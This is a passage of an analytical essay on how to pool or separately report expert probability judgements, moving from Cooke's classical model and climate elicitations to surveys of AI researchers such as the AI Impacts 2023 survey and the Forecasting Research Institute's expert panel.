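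Cooke and colleagues describe these results as improvements of 46 and 65 per cent, which are equivalent to reductions in error of about 32 and 39 per cent. Performance weights therefore cut the error of the equal-weight pool by only about 12 per cent. Most of the improvement in best guesses came from asking for whole distributions and pooling them properly, which requires no test questions.

In a newer test of whether the differences between experts are just luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers to each test question among its members, 1,000 times per study. Shuffling removes any consistent difference in skill between the experts. If luck explained the scores, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95 per cent of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck may still be enough to explain the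 differences in about a fifth of the studies.

That is good evidence that some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty. It is less clear whether a dozen questions can identify the best ones. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 1 depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that such tests validate the method but not the particular weights in any one study.

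### The dispute over the ice sheets

An earlier study, published by Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall in 2013, used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets would add to sea levels. It led to a public argument about what the weights remove. Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal, two Dutch climate researchers, reanalysed the experts' answers in 2015, and Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke criticised the reanalysis.

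De Vries and van de Wal (2016) point out in *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall* that only five of the thirteen experts had a non-negligible weight, which the original paper did not discuss. The original paper also said little about how widely the experts disagreed, especially over extreme outcomes, although scientists did not fully understand several of the processes by which ice sheets break up. A reader could easily mistake the published distribution for the view of all thirteen experts. De Vries and van de Wal add that if only one expert had passed the test, the paper would essentially have represented that person's view.

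In 13 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, a single expert received all the weight, and the number rises to 15 when weights are held constant across questions. They explain that this usually means adding anyone else would only have diluted the best expert's answers. In the larger collection, performance weights had their biggest advantage over equal weights in these cases, where the experts' answers aren't averaged at all.

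De Vries and van de Wal do not dispute that the classical model is robust, and their own method amounted to averaging the experts' values at each probability, an approach that did badly in Colson and Cooke's comparison. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke's main point was that experts who have passed a test are a better basis for a forecast than experts who have not taken one. That is a fair argument about accuracy, but the objection about disclosure still applies. A scientist can be bad at stating percentiles but right about whether tall ice cliffs collapse, so eight experts with little or no weight may still hold a view of ice-sheet physics that a coastal planner should know about.

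In the 2009 CCSP report, written for the US Climate Change Science Program, Morgan and colleagues favoured asking experts to rate their own expertise. Bamber and Aspinall collected such ratings and found them uncorrelated with performance on the test questions. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' rankings of their peers tracked experience and publication record but not performance.

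### Delphi and other consensus methods

An organiser can ask the experts to work towards a common answer instead of combining their answers with a formula. The best-known procedure is Delphi, which dates from the 1960s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, the organiser circulates the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts revise their answers. Over several rounds the answers usually move closer together, and the organiser summarises the last round, for example with a median.

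Delphi keeps experts anonymous to stop a senior or forceful member from dominating. Anonymity cannot show whether experts changed their judgements because they had learned something, since a well-written paragraph can persuade people whoever wrote it. The CCSP report notes that Delphi questionnaires typically cannot handle the technical depth of long interviews with climate scientists. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) compared Delphi with the usual standards for experiments, sampling and questionnaires. He called the conventional version unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, useful at most as an informal exercise.

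Later methods keep the discussion but try to control its effects. Robert Budnitz and colleagues developed a procedure for assessing earthquake hazards at particular sites, in which outside advocates defend rival models before a panel. The panel members evaluate the models and advise on a distribution that represents the whole scientific community, including its disagreements. This can take weeks of each expert's time. SHELF, a protocol associated with the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, also has the group settle on a distribution through discussion. In later versions, the analyst takes an average if the group cannot agree. In another protocol, IDEA, the experts discuss the question but the analyst combines their answers mathematically.

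Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment that compares SHELF, IDEA and the classical model. The CCSP report recommends an approach that doesn't depend on which of them performs best. Experts can usefully discuss the evidence together, so that each hears of studies the others know, and then each give their probabilities privately, so that any remaining disagreement still shows.

### How far the evidence for weighting reaches

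Morgan's side replies briefly to Cooke's results in the CCSP report, which says that Cooke and his colleagues have worked on "rather well defined topics" and that others in decision science are not persuaded that such weighting is advisable. Later evidence weakens the first point. Researchers have since applied the classical model to ice sheets and to an imaginary history of the Great Lakes, and in 2017 the US National Academies recommended it for work on the social cost of carbon, the damage done by each extra tonne of emissions.

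It is harder to establish whether experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the questions that matter. Someone who judges next year's fish catch well has shown a sound sense of how much catches vary. It is less clear how such questions would test a scientist's theory of ocean circulation, since there are no recent collapses to ask about. None of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies had later observations for its questions of interest, and only two of 45 earlier studies did. The tests on held-out questions compare one set of test questions with another. Colson and Cooke accept that decision-makers will reject the weights if they doubt the test questions are relevant.

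They also concede part of Morgan's case. Citing his 2014 review, they say that combining individual assessments into one distribution may not be best in every application, and that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour. The two sides therefore disagree less than the argument about weights suggests. Cooke's results are strong evidence that an analyst who needs one distribution for a measurable quantity should pool whole distributions, and should test the experts if good test questions exist. They provide much less evidence about what to do when experts hold rival theories.

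### Publishing both

A middle position is to publish every expert's distribution alongside a pooled one. Decision-makers can then use a number from the pooled distribution and see the individual judgements behind it. Zickfeld and colleagues did something similar when they printed individual rankings beside an overall one.

For separate reporting to work, readers must be able to derive the pooled result from the individual answers. Bamber and Aspinall published raw answers and weights in a supplement, but de Vries and van de Wal could not reproduce even the equal-weight averages from them, and suspected that the raw data or the averages in the published tables were wrong. A report should name the pooling rule, list the weights, and keep each expert's answers together across questions so that others can try different weights.

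It can also state how much of the pool's spread comes from disagreement. For an equal-weight linear pool:

variance of the pool = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose two experts put the warming from some scenario at 2°C and 4°C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5°C. Their pooled distribution has a mean of 3°C and a variance of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, so 80 per cent of the variance comes from disagreement between them. Two other experts might both expect 3°C, each with a standard deviation of about 1.1°C. Their pooled distribution would have the same mean and variance, but none of the variance would come from disagreement. A summary of "3°C, give or take 1.1°C" would fit both panels, and a reader could tell them apart only from the individual curves or the share of variance due to disagreement.

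## Pooled and separate forecasts in surveys of AI experts

Surveys of AI experts ask for the same kind of judgement that Morgan collected from climate scientists, but usually from far more people and in far less time. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* (2010) names the 2006 aerosol study by Morgan, Adams and Keith as the main model for the survey's questions.

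In *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), experts dated four milestones, including the Turing test, in which an AI has to pass for a human in conversation, and research worthy of a Nobel Prize. Their median answers for the Turing test were a 10 per cent chance by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. The paper reports that the experts strongly disagreed about the timing of the milestones and even their order, which the medians do not show.

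One chart from the survey of AGI-09 conference attendees shows each participant's ranges separately, as Morgan would. A second chart lists the participants in the same order and shows the probability each gave that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity, so readers can check whether those who expected AI soon also expected harm. The charts also expose mistakes. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by a group that later ran much larger surveys, notes that Participant 17 seems to have misunderstood the term "best guess". It also warns that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI, and displaying their answers differently can't correct for that.

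### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023, about 15 per cent of those it approached, for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The survey's best-known results are averages. Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative probability curve. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each set of points, then combined the curves in an equal-weight linear pool. The pooled forecast reached 50 per cent in 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in 2116 for machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

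An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two questions are nearly equivalent, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The form of the question also affected the answers. Researchers asked for the year when the tasks milestone would be 50 per cent likely gave a median of 20 years ahead. Those asked for probabilities at fixed years gave a median of 30 per cent at 20 years and 50 per cent only at 40.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the individual curves. On the occupations question, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near 0 and another near 1. A pooled probability near one half would therefore describe few of the respondents, the situation that worried Morgan in the Atlantic study. Answers to the tasks question show no such split.

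Adamczewski then merged the two questions and took the median of the curves, which gives a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. He also reported that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2048 below 1 per cent, and another quarter put it above 60 per cent. Part of that spread comes from the wording, because different experts saw different versions of the question. He suggests that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

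AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the results as coming soon.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, has surveyed a standing panel every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of very accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments.

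When a question asks for a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI, each panellist gives a middle estimate and lower and upper quartiles. The researchers fit a curve to each set of answers and pool the curves. Across all such questions, 49 per cent of the total variance comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 51 per cent from disagreement between them. The pooled curve is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's own curve, measured by standard deviation.

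The split is an average, so it may not fit any particular question. It also depends on how accurately the experts judge their own uncertainty. If they are overconfident, as most of the experts in earlier sections were, their ranges are too narrow and the 49 per cent is too low.

Profession explains little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers as groups, unlike the natural and social scientists in Nordhaus's survey of climate damage. However, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which covers a narrower subject, reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than staff at the leading companies. The panel's industry group is broader than those companies, which may be why the panel shows no such gap.

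The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers two surveys that updated the panel's views in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Assuming that most panellists do come to agree, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that this will happen by the end of 2039, 50 per cent by the end of 2050 and 75 per cent by the end of 2065.

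The years 2039 and 2065 show how unsure the typical expert is. They are not the views of optimistic and pessimistic experts, and they don't show how far the experts differ from one another. The assumption also matters, because someone who gave all the median answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

The survey in May and June asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

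| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The summary gives no quartiles for these answers, although readers especially need them here. The median could be 10 per cent even if nearly half the panel said 0.1 per cent and nearly half said 50. On a related question, the institute did keep each expert's answers together, dividing each expert's estimate of the risk from AI by the same expert's estimate of the risk from all causes before taking the median. That median was 67 per cent if progress is rapid and about 30 per cent if it is slow.

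### A share of experts reported as a probability

The first version of the panel's white paper contained an error relevant to Keith's warning about treating shares of experts as probabilities. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique posted online within days, quotes the question, which asks "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" the slow, moderate or rapid scenario at the end of 2030.

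The answer to that question is a predicted share of votes. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability of 10 per cent. She expects 80 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15 per cent to choose it if it doesn't. Her predicted share is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 15, or about 22 per cent, which is more than twice the probability she gave.

Murphy and colleagues accepted the criticism and corrected the text, which now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid". They sensibly asked about votes, which researchers can count in 2030 to score the predictions, because nobody can measure objectively whether progress was rapid. But the correction can't recover what panellists meant, and some probably gave their own probability of rapid progress without noticing that the question asked about votes. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem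 by asking for the probability that a majority will agree, although that is still a forecast of a vote.

### A forecast about a Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports medians of 10 per cent by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 10 per cent or less and another quarter gave 50 per cent or more.

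A year later, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, along with a computer-checkable version. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the proof settles the two of Clay's four versions of the problem that amount to a disproof.

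The panel's question has stricter terms and resolves as "yes" only on credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found the solution or substantially helped the humans who found it. Three days after the proof appeared, Clay said in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its process "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The only prize awarded before the panel's forecasts came more than seven years after publication. A similar gap here would push recognition past 2030, and the question would formally resolve as "no".

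On the Brier score, where lower is better, the three forecasts for 2030 do very differently under the two readings:

| Forecast | If the proof counts | If Clay is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Median, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Upper quartile, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The mathematics supports the upper-quartile forecast, but a slow committee would make the lower-quartile one more accurate. Experts who read the terms closely may also have been forecasting how long the committee would take. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the panel study, says in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only 2 per cent for 2027 because of the two-year wait. He gave 40 per cent for 2030 and suspects that the fine print lowered other people's answers. An expert who thought AI had a 50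 per cent chance of succeeding by 2030, and Clay a 40 per cent chance of then confirming it in time, would have answered 20 per cent. Someone who never read the rules and gave AI only a 20 per cent chance of succeeding would have given the same answer. Morgan would have asked about AI's success and Clay's confirmation separately.

Even if the proof counts, one event is weak evidence of who forecasts well. Events that a sound forecaster rates at 20 per cent should happen one time in five, and this result is only two and a half times as likely under a forecast of 50 per cent as under one of 20 per cent. In their written reasons, many of the forecasters who gave high probabilities relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Later reports identified the problem as Navier–Stokes.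 These forecasters were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but a different company published the proof, which makes it harder to judge how much credit they deserve.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Once a survey shows that experts disagree, the next step is to find out what they disagree about. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for the US economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveying economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. They asked for overall forecasts and for forecasts that assumed rapid AI progress. If progress is rapid, the experts expect growth of around 4 per cent a year and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050.

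Such answers let an analyst separate disagreement about the pace of AI progress from disagreement about the effects of very capable AI. In an invented example with two economists, Anna gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance and Ben gives it 30 per cent. Both expect 2 per cent growth without rapid progress, but with it Anna expects 3 per cent and Ben expects 8. Their overall forecasts are therefore 2.2 and 3.8 per cent, a gap of 1.6 points. The gap would shrink to 1.0 points if Ben adopted Anna's view of the pace, and to 0.1 if he instead adopted her view of the effects.

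Karger and colleagues find that real experts, like the hypothetical Anna and Ben, make different economic forecasts mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about the pace of progress. Morgan's 1984 study of coal plants also traced most of the disagreement to beliefs about effects. Research funders who want to narrow the range of economic forecasts would therefore learn more from studies of how firms and workers respond to AI than from another survey about when highly capable AI will arrive.

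The experts in the study strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining workers, even though they disagree about growth. A pooled growth forecast would not show why they disagree or how little the disagreement affects their policy preferences.

### Whether AI experts can predict

Before any elicitation, Morgan wants to know whether anyone can predict the outcome with skill. Some evidence on this exists for AI, mostly over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. On four AI benchmarks, experts gave an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the progress that occurred, and superforecasters gave 9.7 per cent. Across all 38 questions with known answers, many of them about other subjects, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

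The newer panel also underestimated progress on a test of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports median expert forecasts, made in late 2025, of 14 per cent accuracy in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

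Other forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research group, compared what happened in 2025 with the predictions of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. But they were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, and they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

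Good forecasts of next year's benchmarks haven't yet shown which experts to believe about 2050. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Cooke's performance weights would therefore have a weak basis here. Morgan's doubts about predicting behaviour apply most strongly to forecasts of growth and catastrophe, which depend on how governments and firms act. They apply less to the 2023 survey, in which respondents estimated when full automation would be feasible, with instructions to ignore adoption.

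### Large samples and short questionnaires

The survey's sample of 2,778 researchers gives a precise average, and the published charts show the sampling error as a narrow band around the pooled curve. Adamczewski shows that a band wide enough to hold 95 per cent of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. More respondents would narrow the sampling-error band, but would not reduce the 69-year gap between the forecasts from two wordings of the question, or any difference between the researchers who replied and those who ignored the invitation.

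In a long interview, Morgan's interviewers could deal with the wording by putting both questions to the same person, pointing out the gap between the answers and asking for an explanation. The researchers in the 2023 survey typed three numbers and never saw the curves that analysts fitted to them. Some of their numbers also needed questioning. When asked how long it would be until full automation of labour was 50 per cent likely, they gave a median answer of 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the average to 784,000. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks for more thought from its experts, who spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write reasons averaging 92 words, but a long interview demands far more.

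AI Impacts surveyed enough people to give different groups different wordings and measure how much the wording mattered, which a dozen interviews could not do. Thousands of answers can also reveal two clusters, which in a panel of twelve might look like a few stray opinions. A small panel is better for finding out what separates the clusters. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute for this purpose, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about hypothetical measurements of AI's ability to do AI research.

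### Who needs one number

People who cite a survey often choose a single number even when it reports two. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven reported a date for full automation, and six of those gave only the result for tasks, the earlier of the two. None gave only the result for occupations. He argues that publishing the results separately, rather than as a combined estimate, makes it easier for readers to pick the one they already believe.

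Pooling also improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, though it did not beat the extended trend. Some readers can use only a pooled forecast. A finance ministry has to base its budget on one path for growth, and it can compare the median forecast of 2.5 per cent a year in Karger and colleagues' study with the usual official forecast of 2.0 per cent. An insurer has to charge one premium for a policy that covers harm from AI.

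A government preparing for full automation might fund a modest programme on the basis of a pooled forecast of 20 per cent by 2048. Experts who put the chance below 1 per cent would cancel that programme, while those who put it above 60 per cent would call it far too small. Officials may still have to choose a budget, but they can also fund research into why the experts disagree, or choose measures that they can expand quickly if the higher forecasts turn out to be right. To do this, they need to see both groups' forecasts and reasons. Keith thought pooling served a single decision-maker, but government decisions about automation often involve several.

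Pooled and separate forecasts reveal different changes over time. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a shift too small to notice by reading hundreds of separate answers. The average doesn't show how many individual ratings changed by more than one point, which among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times was 15 per cent upward and 11 per cent downward.
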